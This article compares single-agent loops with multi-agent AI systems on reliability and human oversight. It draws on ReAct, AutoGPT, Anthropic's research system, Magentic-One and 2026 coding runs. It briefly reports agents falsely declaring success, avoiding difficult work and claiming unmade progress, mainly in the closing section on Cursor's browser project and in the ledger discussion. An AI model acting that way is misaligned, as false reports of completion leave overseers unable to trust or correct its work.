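# One agent in a loop or many agents working together: reliability and oversight compared

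## What an agent loop is, and what changes when several are connected

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop, choosing an action, receiving the result and choosing again until it stops. Developers use agents to write software, search the web and answer customers. Some developers run a single agent with one record of everything that has happened so far. Others connect several agents, each with its own loop and record, and let them pass messages. This choice affects how often the system gets its task right and how well the people responsible for it can follow what it does and stop it.

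### The model and its tools

A language model takes in text and produces more text, one token at a time. A token is a word or part of a word, and a thousand tokens is about 750 English words. The text available to the model at a given step is its context, and the context window is the maximum length of that text. A model keeps nothing from one call to the next, so the program that calls it has to include in the context any earlier events that the next output should take into account.

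A model can only produce text, so it acts on the world through tool calls. A tool call is output in an agreed format that names a function and its inputs, such as a request to look up an order. The program around the model, which engineers call the harness, runs the function and adds the result to the context, and the model continues from there. In *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, the software developer Willison (2025) writes that an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". The goal implies a stopping condition for the loop.

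Willison had earlier gathered 211 definitions of "agent" on Twitter, and usage still varied after he chose his own. In October 2025, OpenAI told journalists that an agent is a system that can work independently on a user's behalf (Willison, 2025). That definition doesn't specify where one agent ends and the next begins, so it is hard to use for counting agents.

### The ReAct loop

The loop goes back to ReAct, a method proposed by Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022). In earlier chain-of-thought prompting, a model reasoned in writing but could not check facts against an outside source, while other systems had a model issue actions without written reasoning. ReAct alternates reasoning and action. The model writes a thought, takes an action, receives an observation, and writes its next thought after reading the observation.

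For a single agent, the notation of Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, comes down to three lines:

```
aₜ = π(hₜ)
oₜ = E(aₜ)
hₜ₊₁ = hₜ ⊕ (aₜ, oₜ)
```

The history at step t is hₜ, and h₀ contains only the task. The policy π (in practice, the language model) turns the history into an action aₜ. The environment E (whatever the tools reach) turns the action into an observation oₜ. The harness then appends both to the history (⊕ stands for appending), and the next step starts from the longer history. If the history outgrows the context window, the harness has to cut some of it.

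Yao and colleagues write the policy as the probability of an action given the context, π(aₜ | cₜ). This is closer to what happens in practice, because a model assigns probabilities to possible continuations, and the same history can lead to different actions unless the developer makes the model always choose the most likely one. Yao and colleagues also count a thought as an action, although it only adds to the context for later steps and doesn't change anything outside the model or return an observation.

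*Building effective agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, lists refunds among the actions a customer-support agent can take. Suppose a customer asks such an agent to refund a $40 order. The starting history h₀ contains her message, the shop's rule that it refunds orders within 30 days of delivery, and descriptions of tools for reading an order, issuing a refund and sending an email.

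| Step | Action aₜ | Observation oₜ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Tool call: read the order | Delivered 12 days ago, price $40, no refund so far |
| 1 | Thought: 12 days is within the 30-day limit, so the shop owes $40 | None |
| 2 | Tool call: pay back $40 | Payment confirmed |
| 3 | Tool call: email the customer about the refund | Email sent |
| 4 | Finish | None |

By step 2 the context contains the rule, the order record and the model's conclusion. But the model checks the 30-day rule only in its own reasoning. If it gets the date arithmetic wrong, no outside check catches the error, and the payment goes ahead. A developer could put the same comparison into ordinary code inside the payment tool, which would then reject a late refund whatever the model had concluded.

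Yao and colleagues tested the method mainly with Google's PaLM-540B, putting a handful of worked examples in the prompt. In ALFWorld, a text game set in a simulated household, the best ReAct prompt solved 71% of 134 games, against 45% for the best prompt without thoughts. In a simulated web shop, the success rates were 40% with thoughts and 30.1% without. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles, ReAct did slightly worse than chain-of-thought reasoning without tools, answering 27.4% correctly against 29.4%. The researchers also labelled a sample of failures by hand. Invented facts or reasoning accounted for 56% of the failures under chain-of-thought and none under ReAct. But reasoning errors made up a larger share of ReAct's failures (47% against 16%), and one frequent error was repeating previous thoughts and actions.

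Researchers disagree about why ReAct helped. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) attributes its performance in settings such as ALFWorld to how closely the prompt's examples resemble the task, and finds that neither the alternation of thought and action nor the particular content of the thoughts explains it. Even replacing words with synonyms hurt the results. This is a serious objection to ReAct as a way of prompting a model to plan, but a weaker one to the loop as an engineering design, because an agent that has to read an order before refunding it needs observations regardless of how it learned to use them. Willison points out that many model providers have since built the tool-calling pattern into their interfaces.

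### AutoGPT

AutoGPT, an open-source program built on OpenAI's GPT-4, brought the loop to a wide public in March 2023. Its documentation describes the idea as letting a model decide what to do over and over, and feeding the results back into the prompt. The user supplied a role and a short list of goals, and the model drew up its own plan for reaching them. *AutoGPT's Prompt* (2023) reproduces a prompt whose goals were to increase net worth, grow a Twitter account, and develop and manage several businesses. At each step the model had to return a thought, its reasoning, a plan, a criticism of itself and a single command from a list of about twenty.

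AutoGPT often went in circles, Analytics India Magazine reported about a month after the project began. The update rule suggests a reason. AutoGPT's prompt gave its short-term memory limit as about 4,000 words and instructed the model to save anything important to files. Once the record of a failed attempt drops out of hₜ, the model receives much the same input as before the attempt, so it is likely to take much the same action. In *Dissecting Auto-GPT's prompt*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a programmer who ran the prompts by hand found that each of the model's replies seemed to enter the next prompt twice, a bug that would have used up the space faster. Lost history is probably not the whole explanation, because ReAct repeated itself even in runs of at most seven steps. Yao and colleagues suspected that this was partly because the model always took the most likely continuation.

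In *Auto-GPT for Online Decision Making*, Yang, Yue and He (2023) tested the design on 50 shopping instructions. With GPT-4, it bought something in 68% of cases and met the whole request in 24%. With the weaker GPT-3.5, it met the whole request in 12%. These results come from the models of 2023 and are weak evidence of what a loop of this kind can do now.

AutoGPT was at its core one loop, although its commands included starting, messaging and deleting other "GPT agents". In the run that the forum post describes, a helper received a prompt and returned text, and the main loop did everything else. When the main loop asked a helper for story ideas about flowers and their meanings, it did not pass on the list of meanings it had just found. The programmer concluded that the helpers made no decision that the main model could not have made itself, removed them, and cut the number of model calls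 roughly in half. AutoGPT's successors include both pared-down single loops like his and frameworks for connecting many agents, and AutoGPT is now the name of a platform for building automated workflows.

### Counting agents

In a single-agent system, one loop with one running history makes all the decisions. A multi-agent system has two or more loops with separate contexts that exchange messages or share stored state. Kim and colleagues make the same distinction, based on whether a system has one agent or more than one.

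With several loops, each agent i has its own history, hᵢ,ₜ, and chooses its actions from that history alone. It learns what another agent has seen only through a message or a shared store. Suppose one agent at the refund desk reads orders and another makes payments. If the message between them is "eligible, $40", the paying agent cannot recheck the delivery date, because the date never entered its context. Kim and colleagues describe this as a tax on coordination, since agents have to compress what they know into messages and lose some of it. In return, the developer gets more total context and can run work in parallel. In *Anthropic*, a post about that company's research tool, Willison considers the main benefit to be that each subtask has its own context. The limit for one context was 200,000 tokens at the time.

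Systems also differ in which agents can message each other. Agents may send their results only to a common collection point, communicate only with a coordinator, all communicate with one another, or combine a coordinator with some direct exchange. Five agents that all communicate with one another have ten links, while a coordinator with five subagents needs five.

Some single-agent systems resemble multi-agent ones. AutoGPT's model criticised its own plan at every step, but the system had one agent because the criticism came from the same model in the same context and went into the same history. Kim and colleagues also class self-reflection as single-agent. A system can take outside advice and still have one agent. Yang and colleagues inserted suggestions from a small model trained to imitate shoppers into AutoGPT's prompt, which raised its success with GPT-4 from 24% to as much as 32%, but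 the main loop still made every decision.

A subagent that another agent starts through a tool call is harder to classify, because the calling agent sends a request and receives an observation, as it would with any other tool. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, delegates some research tasks this way. Whether the system has one agent or two depends on what the call starts. If it starts a second model that chooses its own tools and accumulates its own history, the system has two agents, and the caller receives a summary of a run it has not seen. If the call just sends a prompt to a model and returns its answer, as with AutoGPT's helpers in the forum example, the system still has one agent.

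Fixed code can also call a model several times. A program might have a model classify the customer's email, use ordinary code to compare the dates and issue the refund, and then have the model draft a reply. Anthropic calls this a workflow, because code written in advance determines the path, and keeps the word "agent" for systems in which the model directs the process. By that definition, this program contains no agent, and neither does one that passes a draft back and forth between a writing call and an evaluating call. If each stage is itself a model choosing tools in a loop, the fixed code connects several agents, and the result is a multi-agent system.

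### Reliability and oversight

Reliability means that a system produces a correct result and does so again on repeated runs. For the refund desk, a correct result is one payment of $40 to the right customer and one accurate email or, if the order arrived 31 days ago, no payment and a polite refusal. A desk that refused every request would be consistent but not reliable. A high average success rate doesn't guarantee reliability either. If each run succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that k runs in a row all succeed is pᵏ, so at p = 0.9, eight runs in a row all succeed about 43% of the time. Results can also vary for reasons other than chance. Yao and colleagues had their model always choose the most likely continuation, and its success rate in ALFWorld still ranged from 48% to 71% across six prompts that differed only in which worked examples they contained and in what order.

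Oversight is people's ability to see what agents do, understand it, and correct or stop it in time. To see what agents do, people need a trace, the recorded sequence of outputs, tool calls and results. At the refund desk, they also need to be able to tell why the agent took the order to be within 30 days, and to stop the refund before the money leaves. Yao and colleagues argued that ReAct helps with all of this, since a person can read the thoughts and even edit one mid-run to change what follows. The 2024 critique gives some reason for caution, because if the content of the thoughts did not explain ReAct's performance, a sensible-looking thought may be a poor guide to why the agent acted as it did.

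An agent's actions can also be controlled from outside the model. AutoGPT prompted the model to make every decision without the user's help, but by default the surrounding program held each command until the user authorised it. Anthropic's guide recommends limiting the number of steps and describes agents pausing for human feedback.

These definitions allow three designs. With one agent in one loop, the same model reads the order, checks the date, pays the $40 and writes the email, all in a single history. With a lead agent and subagents, the lead divides the case among subagents that each have their own context, then combines their results. In a pipeline, each agent handles one stage and passes on its output. Either code fixes the order in advance, or agents post messages that trigger other agents.

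## The case for one agent in one loop

Cognition built its programming agent, Devin, as a single agent and published its reasons in June 2025. *Don't Build Multi-Agents* (Yan, 2025) starts from the common design of a lead agent with subagents. In its example, the task is to build a copy of the mobile game Flappy Bird. One subagent has to make a moving background with green pipes, and another has to make a bird that the player can move up and down. The first misreads its part and builds a background that looks like Super Mario Bros. The second makes a bird that moves nothing like the one in the game. The lead agent then has to combine two pieces that don't fit.

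Yan argues that copying the original request to every subagent doesn't solve this, because in production the request usually belongs to a longer conversation, and the agent has often called tools before deciding how to split the work. Any detail of that history can change what a subtask means. His first principle is therefore to share full traces, not just individual messages. But two subagents that start from the same history and work at the same time still can't see each other's work, so they may return a bird and a background in different visual styles. Yan's second principle covers this case: "Actions carry implicit decisions, and conflicting decisions carry bad results."

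The same could happen at the refund desk. If a lead agent tells one subagent to refund $40 and another to write to the customer, the first may refund her card while the second tells her to expect store credit, even though both followed their instructions. A single agent would write the email after making the payment, with the confirmation in its context.

Yan recommends ruling out by default any design that breaks either principle. The simplest design that follows both is a single loop with one continuous history. He cites Claude Code, whose subagents in June 2025 mostly answered questions, wrote no code and never worked in parallel with the main agent. He also describes programming tools of 2024 in which a large model described an edit and a small model rewrote the file. The small model often made the wrong edit because of slight ambiguities in the description, and by 2025 a single model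 more often chose and made the edit. He also did not favor letting agents talk through their differences, because he thought the agents of 2025 could not do this much more reliably than one agent could work alone. jxnl.co's *Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems* (2025), which introduces a later session with Yan, compares passing context between agents to a game of telephone.

Yan bases this argument on engineering experience. He reports no measurements, and his company sells a product built this way. The argument is strongest for agents that change something, such as a file or a customer's account. Two subagents that only look things up may give conflicting answers, but the lead agent can compare them before it acts.

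### Long tasks in a single history

One model averaged 8 million tokens and 154 turns per problem on a set of programming tasks, according to *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* (2026). A single agent working on a task of that size needs a way to keep track of its goal and clear out old material.

One option is for the model to write down all its steps before the loop carries them out. A person can read the plan before anything happens, and later steps stay tied to the request. But the model writes the plan before it has seen any results. Suppose the plan is to read the order, pay $40 and send an email. If the order record shows that the shop has already refunded $20, the plan no longer fits. A ReAct loop can take the $20 into account, but it has no fixed plan to follow, and in Yao and colleagues' tests it often repeated itself.

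A written task list is a compromise in which the agent writes down the steps, marks them off as it goes, and changes the list when a result calls for it. The harness can also repeat the current list at the end of the context at every step, and there is some evidence that this position matters. In *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, Anchan and Sen (2026) gave a small open model, gpt-oss-20b, 100 arithmetic problems with varying amounts of irrelevant text between the instructions and the question. The arithmetic error rate hardly changed, from 5.5% without the extra text to 6% with about 63,000 tokens of it, but the share of replies that left out the required answer line rose from zero to 25.5%. In most of those replies, the number was right. Anchan and Sen expect that repeating the instruction next to the question would help, but did not test this. Putting the task list at the end of the context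 repeats the remaining steps in the same way.

An agent can clear old material from its context by replacing it with a summary, which engineers call compaction. *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* reports that current agents do this when the context is nearly full or at fixed intervals, regardless of what they are doing at the time. Yan suggests using a separate model to compress the history into key events and decisions. Cognition fine-tuned a small model for this, and he says the job is hard to get right. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) describes another method, context folding, in which the agent branches off to do a subtask and then keeps only a short summary of the branch. An agent can also save notes to files, as AutoGPT was prompted to do. A file preserves exact figures outside the context, but it only helps if the agent knows to read it again.

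All of these methods can lose information. A summary that reads "customer eligible" drops the delivery date, just as the message "eligible, $40" did. Anchan and Sen treat the loss from compaction as the same as the loss from a handoff between agents. So a single agent on a long task can't fully follow Yan's first principle either, because its later steps don't have the full trace.

### The information argument

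Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, turned the idea that messages lose information into a proof. Let Y be the correct answer to a question. Let C be the full context available to a single agent, including its own earlier reasoning, and let M be the messages that agents pass to each other in a multi-agent system. The argument then takes four lines:

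```
M = g(C)
I(Y;C) ≥ I(Y;M)
H(Y|C) ≤ H(Y|M)
Pₑ(C) ≤ Pₑ(M)
```

The first line is the premise that the agents produce their messages from the context alone, possibly with some randomness unrelated to the answer. The mutual information I(Y;C) is how much knowing C reduces the uncertainty about Y. The second line follows from the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory that processing a signal cannot add information about its source. H(Y|C) is the uncertainty about the answer that remains once C is known, so the third line restates the second.

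Pₑ(C) is the lowest error rate that any method could achieve by looking only at C. The last line holds because anyone with the full context can generate the same messages from it and apply the best possible rule for answering from those messages, with the same error rate. The best rule for the full context is at least as good as that. At the refund desk, an agent with the whole order record could write itself the note "eligible, $40" and pay based on that, but it could also recheck the date. The two designs have the same minimum error rate if the note contains everything the payment depends on.

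*Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) proves a similar result for a central decision-maker that sees every agent's output. It presents the result as a sanity check, not a reason to centralise, because in practice the context window limits how much one agent can take in.

The premise M = g(C) fails when subagents fetch new information. If a subagent searches and reads a page the lead agent has never seen, the subagent's message depends on that page as well as on C. *The Reasoning Trap* (2026) makes the same distinction for agents in discussion. Information about the evidence cannot increase from round to round if the agents only exchange messages, but it can if one of them looks at the evidence again.

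An experiment in *Global Coherence* (2026) shows how much a missing fact can matter. Each of 40 tasks contained a log of 60 changes to a shared setting, and the agent had to name the current version. When the experimenters hid the last change, the log fitted three answers equally well, so a guess would be right a third of the time. One model at three levels of reasoning effort solved 12, 17 and 14 of the 40 tasks. A planner paired with a verifier solved 13, and a majority vote over five samples solved 13 of 39. With the last change visible, all of these arrangements solved every task.

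A defender of the single agent can reply that this agent could run the same search. The page would then be part of C, and the inequality would hold again. The dispute is then about whether one context can hold everything that several agents would have read, and whether the model can use it well.

The proof also assumes an ideal reader, since Pₑ(C) is the error rate of the best possible method. A language model may do much worse. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, proves that messages add no information when all agents hold the same evidence, but warns that this does not settle which design will be more accurate. A real model can improve by doing more computation on the same text, and discussion is one way to do that. For example, a second agent that rereads the order record adds no information but may still notice a wrong date. Tran and Kiela accept this limit. They write C̃ for the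 part of the context that a model can effectively use, and their proof does not rank C̃ against M.

The inequality doesn't include token budgets, so the claim that a single agent does at least as well on an equal budget has to be tested by experiment.

### Tran and Kiela's experiment

Tran and Kiela matched systems on thinking tokens, the tokens a model uses to reason before it answers. They tested the systems on FRAMES and the four-step questions in MuSiQue, both of which require several linked facts. The models were Qwen3-30B-A3B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

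The single agent received the question and answered it in one call without tools, so it was not a ReAct loop. The five multi-agent designs each divided the same token allowance among their agents. In the sequential design, a planner split the question into steps, one agent worked on each step in turn, and an aggregator gave the answer. In the parallel-subtask design, agents worked on separate parts at the same time. The parallel-roles design gave the whole question to two solvers, a fact extractor and a sceptic. In the debate, two agents answered and then criticised each other. In the ensemble, several agents answered independently and a judge chose one answer.

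The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over the four models and both sets of questions.

| Thinking-token cap | Single agent | Sequential | Parallel subtasks | Parallel roles | Debate | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0 | 36.4 | 32.2 | 36.3 | 37.0 | 28.0 |
| 500 | 39.0 | 37.6 | 34.2 | 36.5 | 38.0 | 31.0 |
| 1,000 | 41.8 | 37.9 | 36.9 | 38.1 | 38.8 | 33.3 |
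| 2,000 | 42.1 | 38.9 | 38.3 | 39.8 | 40.3 | 37.2 |
| 5,000 | 42.7 | 38.6 | 39.6 | 41.7 | 42.0 | 41.1 |
| 10,000 | 42.6 | 38.7 | 39.9 | 42.3 | 42.0 | 42.0 |

The single agent had the highest average at every token cap from 500 upwards, although its lead over parallel roles was down to 0.3 percentage points at 10,000. The systems did not have to use their full allowance. At the 10,000 cap on FRAMES, Qwen3 used about 1,300 thinking tokens as a single agent, with 26.3% accuracy, and about 4,850 with parallel roles, with 27.1% accuracy.

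At 100 tokens, most of the multi-agent designs did better. Tran and Kiela explain that neither kind of system can produce useful reasoning in so few tokens. Unequal token use probably also explains much of the exception, since their token counts suggest that the Gemini models can exceed the cap. On FRAMES, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 65.4% in the sequential design and 36.8% as a single agent, but it reported 281 thinking tokens in the sequential design and only 84 as a single agent. With the two open models, which stayed within the cap, the sequential design led by 0.7 to 3.4 points.

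Debate sometimes beat the standard single agent at larger budgets too. With Gemini 2.5 Pro on MuSiQue and a cap of 5,000 tokens, debate scored 47.0% and the standard single agent scored 41.9%. A single agent prompted to first consider several interpretations scored 45.5%, with about half as many reported thinking tokens as debate.

Tran and Kiela also removed the cap and compared the single agent with the sequential design on five versions of Gemini. The single agent scored higher on all five, but by 0.3 points or less on four of them. On the newest, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, the single agent scored 49.1% and the sequential design 48.9%. These results are stronger evidence that splitting up the reasoning doesn't help than that it does harm.

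The designs also made different mistakes. On MuSiQue with Gemini 2.5 Flash at 1,000 tokens, the single agent correctly answered 124 questions that the sequential system got wrong, and the reverse happened on 72. The sequential system considered about twice as many people, places and other entities. This sometimes turned up an answer that the single agent had missed, but it also led the system away from the question.

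To test what happens when a model cannot fully use its context, Tran and Kiela let Qwen3 reason, damaged the text of its reasoning, and had it answer from the damaged version. When they replaced 30% of the tokens with random ones, the single agent scored 24.3% and the sequential design 21.7%. When they replaced 70%, the sequential design led by 22.5% to 20.0%. It also led by about one point when they masked 70% of the tokens. The single agent stayed ahead at the heaviest level of deletion, and regardless of how many irrelevant sentences they added. The reversals under heavy replacement and masking fit the theory, but the test doesn't represent a long task well, because the question stayed intact and the damaged text was the model's own short reasoning rather than a long record of tool results.

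### How well models use long contexts

There is considerable evidence that models use long contexts poorly. Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 4, and found that they became less reliable as the input grew, even on simple tasks. Anchan and Sen collect related findings. In one benchmark, 11 of 13 models fell below half their short-context score at 32,000 tokens. Another study found that accuracy drops with length even when the model has found the relevant passage, and a third found that errors already in the context make further errors more likely. *Beyond the Leaderboard* reports that, in logs of long runs, programming agents increasingly reread files and repeated failed tool calls. Most of these results concern models from 2025 or earlier, and the effect may be larger or smaller in current models.

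Anchan and Sen put the trade-off into a simple model. Let ε(c) be the probability that a step fails when the context contains c tokens, and let g(c) = −log(1 − ε(c)), so that the losses from successive steps add up. A single agent's context grows at every step, and g(c) may grow with it. A system that hands over to a fresh agent every few steps keeps c small but pays a cost h for each handoff. It comes out ahead when

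```
Σ g(growing context) − Σ g(fresh contexts) > h × number of handoffs
```

If longer contexts don't increase errors, splitting the task can't help, which is consistent with Tran and Kiela's conclusion. If they do, splitting may be better when the task is long enough.

Anchan and Sen tested this on ledgers, in which gpt-oss-20b had to keep a running balance over 20, 50 or 100 transactions. Some transactions referred to earlier ones only by an identifier, so the model had to find the amount in its history or its notes. The single agent kept everything in one conversation. In the split version, a new agent took over every five transactions with a short note from the previous one. The single agent's failure rate per step rose from 2.7% with less than 2,000 tokens of context to about 71% above 36,000. Of the 100 ledgers at each length, the single agent got the final balance right on 49, 4 and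 0, and the split version on 64, 18 and 10. The test used one small model with little room to reason, and the split version generated about twice as many tokens on the shortest ledgers. Anchan and Sen predicted that splitting would start to help at about 10 transactions, but they ran no ledgers that short.

A single agent could also write itself the same note every five transactions and clear the rest of its history. The model would then see essentially the same text at each step. The ledger test is therefore good evidence for keeping contexts short, but it is not evidence that several agents work better than one agent that compacts often.

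### Parallel work and checking

A single loop takes its steps one after another, so several agents can finish sooner if a task requires reading 40 unrelated documents. A single agent can make up some of the lost time by issuing several tool calls in one step, but all the results still end up in one context.

For questions with short answers, a developer can also run the same model several times in parallel, with no messages between the runs, and take a vote. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi reports results by Choi and colleagues for 14 combinations of model and benchmark. A single run averaged 67.0%, a five-agent debate 71.5%, and a vote over five samples 74.7%. But voting is hard to apply to a long piece of code, and it doesn't split the reading among the runs.

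An agent that checks its own work uses the same history that led to any mistakes. Anchan and Sen cite earlier research in which models that reconsidered the same evidence in the same context tended to repeat their errors. They think a checker with a fresh context would catch more errors, but call this plausible rather than established, because a proper test would have to run the same checking prompt on the same work in both the original context and a fresh one.

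Cognition now uses checkers of this kind. Yan (2026), in *Multi-Agents*, revised his position in April 2026 and now favours systems in which several agents contribute to a task but only one writes. Cognition's review agent finds an average of two bugs in each set of changes Devin proposes, and Yan classes about 58% of them as severe. The review works best when the reviewer has seen none of the coding agent's history. He attributes this partly to the reviewer's shorter context and partly to its freedom to question what the user asked for. It is an exception to his earlier rule about sharing full traces. The coding agent then uses its own history to decide which reported bugs to act on. Yan gives no figures for false alarms or for how many of the same bugs Devin would have found by rereading its own code.

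Cognition also lets one model consult a stronger one on difficult points, and gives the stronger model a copy of the full context. Cognition's own small model was not good enough at recognising when to consult the stronger one, but the arrangement worked between leading models from different companies.

A manager Devin can now split a large task among child Devins, which is a further departure from the 2025 essay. Yan says this is consistent with having a single writer, but it is hard to see how if the children do parts of the work themselves. He reports that managers gave overly detailed instructions without knowing the code well enough, and that agents assumed their children knew things they had never been told. Child agents also didn't share discoveries with their siblings by default. Cognition is still working on these problems, and Yan still considers open-ended negotiation among large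 groups of agents "mostly a distraction".

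## The case for a lead agent with subagents

Some tasks require more reading than one context window can hold. Suppose a question depends on 40 documents of 20,000 tokens each. That is 800,000 tokens, four times the 200,000-token window of Anthropic's research tool in June 2025. A lead agent could give eight subagents five documents each. Each subagent would read 100,000 tokens and return a 1,000-token report, leaving the lead agent 8,000 tokens to read. If each document takes a minute, the subagents, working in parallel, would finish reading in five minutes, while a single agent would need 40. The lead agent can also compare the reports before using them and start another subagent if two reports conflict.

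Tran and Kiela's proof doesn't cover this case, since the subagents fetch new text. But a single agent could read the documents in batches and compact each batch into a 1,000-token summary. This would lose about as much detail as using subagents and take longer, so the lead agent's clearest advantage is speed. The subagents' independence may also help. A single agent carries its notes from one batch into the next, so an early mistake can affect how it interprets every later batch, while each subagent starts without those notes.

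### Anthropic's research system

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a commercial product with this design. A user might ask for a list of companies that make AI agents. The system then works as follows:

1. The lead agent works out an approach and saves its plan to a memory outside its context. The plan then survives if the harness has to cut the context.
2. The lead agent starts subagents, usually three to five at a time. It gives each one an objective, a format for the answer, guidance on tools and sources, and limits on what to cover.
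3. Each subagent searches in its own context, beginning with short, broad queries. After each result, it considers what is still missing and chooses the next query.
4. Each subagent sends back a condensed report. The lead agent waits for the whole batch, combines the reports and decides whether it needs more research.
5. A separate citation agent goes through the finished report and the documents, and works out where the citations belong.

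Early versions of Anthropic's system started as many as 50 subagents for simple queries, so Anthropic added rules to the prompts about how much effort to use. Under these rules, finding a simple fact takes one agent and 3 to 10 tool calls, a comparison takes two to four subagents with 10 to 15 calls each, and complex research takes more than ten subagents. Willison also quotes an instruction in the published prompts for the lead agent to leave extensive tool calls to its subagents.

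Anthropic reports that running work in parallel cut research time by up to 90% on complex queries. Part of that reduction came from letting each subagent make three or more tool calls at once, which a single agent can also do.

### What the 90.2% gain shows

In an internal research evaluation at Anthropic, a team of Claude Sonnet 4 subagents led by Claude Opus 4 did 90.2% better than Claude Opus 4 working alone. One task was to find all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The team split up the list and found the answers, while the single agent searched slowly, one step at a time, and failed.

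Anthropic gives only this relative gain, not the two scores. If the maximum score was 100%, the single agent must have scored below 53%, because a 90.2% gain on any higher score would exceed 100%.

The two systems probably also used very different numbers of tokens. In Anthropic's data, an agent typically uses about four times as many tokens as a chat, and a multi-agent system about 15 times as many as a chat. If those averages apply here, the team used nearly four times as many tokens as the single agent. Anthropic also found that token use alone explained 80% of the variance in scores on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web. Adding the number of tool calls and the choice of model raised this to 95%. Anthropic concludes that multi-agent systems work "mainly because they help spend enough tokens to solve the problem".

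So the 90.2% combines the effects of using more tokens and using a different design, and the published figures don't separate them. A fairer test would let the single agent use as many tokens as the team, either by compacting its history and searching further or by running several times and choosing the best answer. Anthropic could reply that one agent with one context window has no good way to use that many tokens, and that the design is meant to make this possible. That is a reasonable reply for questions like the one about board members. It supports using more tokens for wide searches, but it doesn't show that a team gets better results from the same number of tokens.

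The 80% figure is a correlation, and Anthropic doesn't say which runs it compared, so it doesn't show that any particular agent would score higher with more tokens. The model mattered too, since upgrading from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4 helped more than doubling Sonnet 3.7's token budget did.

Anthropic also designed the evaluation, and it doesn't report how many questions it used or how it chose them. It used a language model to grade research reports on factual accuracy, citations, completeness, quality of sources and efficient use of tools. Scoring completeness probably favours the system that searches more widely, although users may well want a wider search. Human testers found that early agents chose search-optimised content farms over academic papers and personal blogs, a fault the automated evaluations had missed.

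Anthropic considers the design a poor fit when agents need the same context or depend heavily on each other's work. It also says that most coding tasks offer less truly parallel work than research does. These reservations are close to Cognition's objection.

### Magentic-One's ledgers

Magentic-One, a system from Microsoft Research, has a lead agent called the Orchestrator, which keeps written records of what the team knows and how far it has got (Fourney, Bansal and colleagues, *Magentic-One*, 2024). The Orchestrator directs a web-browsing agent, a file-reading agent, a programming agent and a terminal that runs code. The terminal is really a tool, since it contains no language model. According to *Optimizing Sequential Multi-Step Tasks with Parallel LLM Agents* (2025), the Orchestrator calls on the others one at a time, so the design doesn't save time through parallel work. The design's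 main benefits are that each agent has only a few actions to choose from and that the Orchestrator checks progress after every step.

One test task is to find the two US cities where presidents were born that lie farthest apart from west to east. The Orchestrator first fills in a task ledger with the facts given in the task, the facts to look up (each president's birthplace), the facts to work out (which cities lie farthest west and east), and any educated guesses from the model's memory. It then writes a plan that assigns steps to the agents. Because the ledger labels the guesses, the agents can use them if the search fails, but without treating them as established facts.

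At every step, the Orchestrator also fills in a progress ledger by answering five questions:

- Is the request complete?
- Is the team repeating itself?
- Is it making progress?
- Which agent should act next?
- What should that agent do?

If the answers indicate a loop or a lack of progress, a counter goes up by one. Once the counter passes two, the Orchestrator considers what may have gone wrong, updates the task ledger and writes a new plan. All the agents then clear their contexts. This directly addresses the repetition seen in ReAct and AutoGPT, though a single agent could keep the same ledgers and counter.

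To test the ledgers, Fourney and colleagues replaced the Orchestrator with a simple version that only chose which agent would act next. Performance fell by 31% on GAIA, a set of questions that require web searches, files and code. The simple version lacked ledgers, a plan, loop detection and explicit instructions to the other agents, so the test doesn't show which of these mattered. The test also didn't include a single agent with the same ledgers.

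Using 2024 models, the full system correctly answered 38% of GAIA's test questions, compared with 92% for people. Fourney and colleagues suggest that the agent team's overhead helps on long tasks and causes extra errors on short ones. Their results support this only in part. On AssistantBench, a set of time-consuming web questions, the system scored below the best competitor on easy questions (73.4% against 81%) and slightly above it on hard ones (14.8% against 13.3%). On GAIA, it was slightly ahead at the easiest level (54.8% against 53.8%) and behind at the hardest (22.9% against 26.5%).

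A ledger also gives people something short to read. The system in *Magentic-UI* (2025) keeps the progress ledger and asks the user to approve any new plan. *MechMath Agent Team* (2026) describes a system for mathematical research whose ledger lists each task's ID, description, owner and status. Software checks that every pending task has an owner, and the ledger's fixed format is meant to stop agents from using vague language to claim progress they haven't made. But such checks can't establish whether a proof marked as finished is correct.

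### Large coding runs in 2026

In 2026, several developers published accounts of agents building large programs. Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* describes a web browser built by agents at Cursor, a maker of programming tools. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* reports on a project at Anthropic. Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* covers his use of Claude to translate Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, into the programming language Rust. Lin's *Agent swarms and the new model economics* describes how Cursor's agents rebuilt the database program SQLite.

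| Project | Agents | Output | Reported cost | Who divided the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web browser | Hundreds at once | Over 1 million lines in about a week | Not given | Planner agents |
| C compiler | 16 | 100,000 lines in two weeks | Just under $20,000 | Each agent chose its own tasks |
| Bun | 64 at once | Over 1 million lines in 11 days | About $165,000 | Sumner, using scripted loops |
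| SQLite | Not given | A database that passed the full test suite | $1,339 to $10,565 | Planner agents |

The cost for Bun is an estimate based on Anthropic's public prices. Willison (2026) points out that Sumner didn't have to pay it, because he works at Anthropic, which owns Bun.

Lin first asked a single Claude Opus 4.5 agent to build the browser. The agent lost track of what it was doing and kept stopping to declare success. He then tried a group of agents with equal roles, which claimed tasks in a shared file and locked the file while they used it. Agents forgot to release the locks, and 20 of them got about as much done as two or three. Even after Cursor replaced the locks, the agents avoided difficult work and made small, safe changes. Cursor then gave the agents different roles. Planners study the code and create tasks, workers each carry out one task, and a judge decides at the end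 of each cycle whether to continue.

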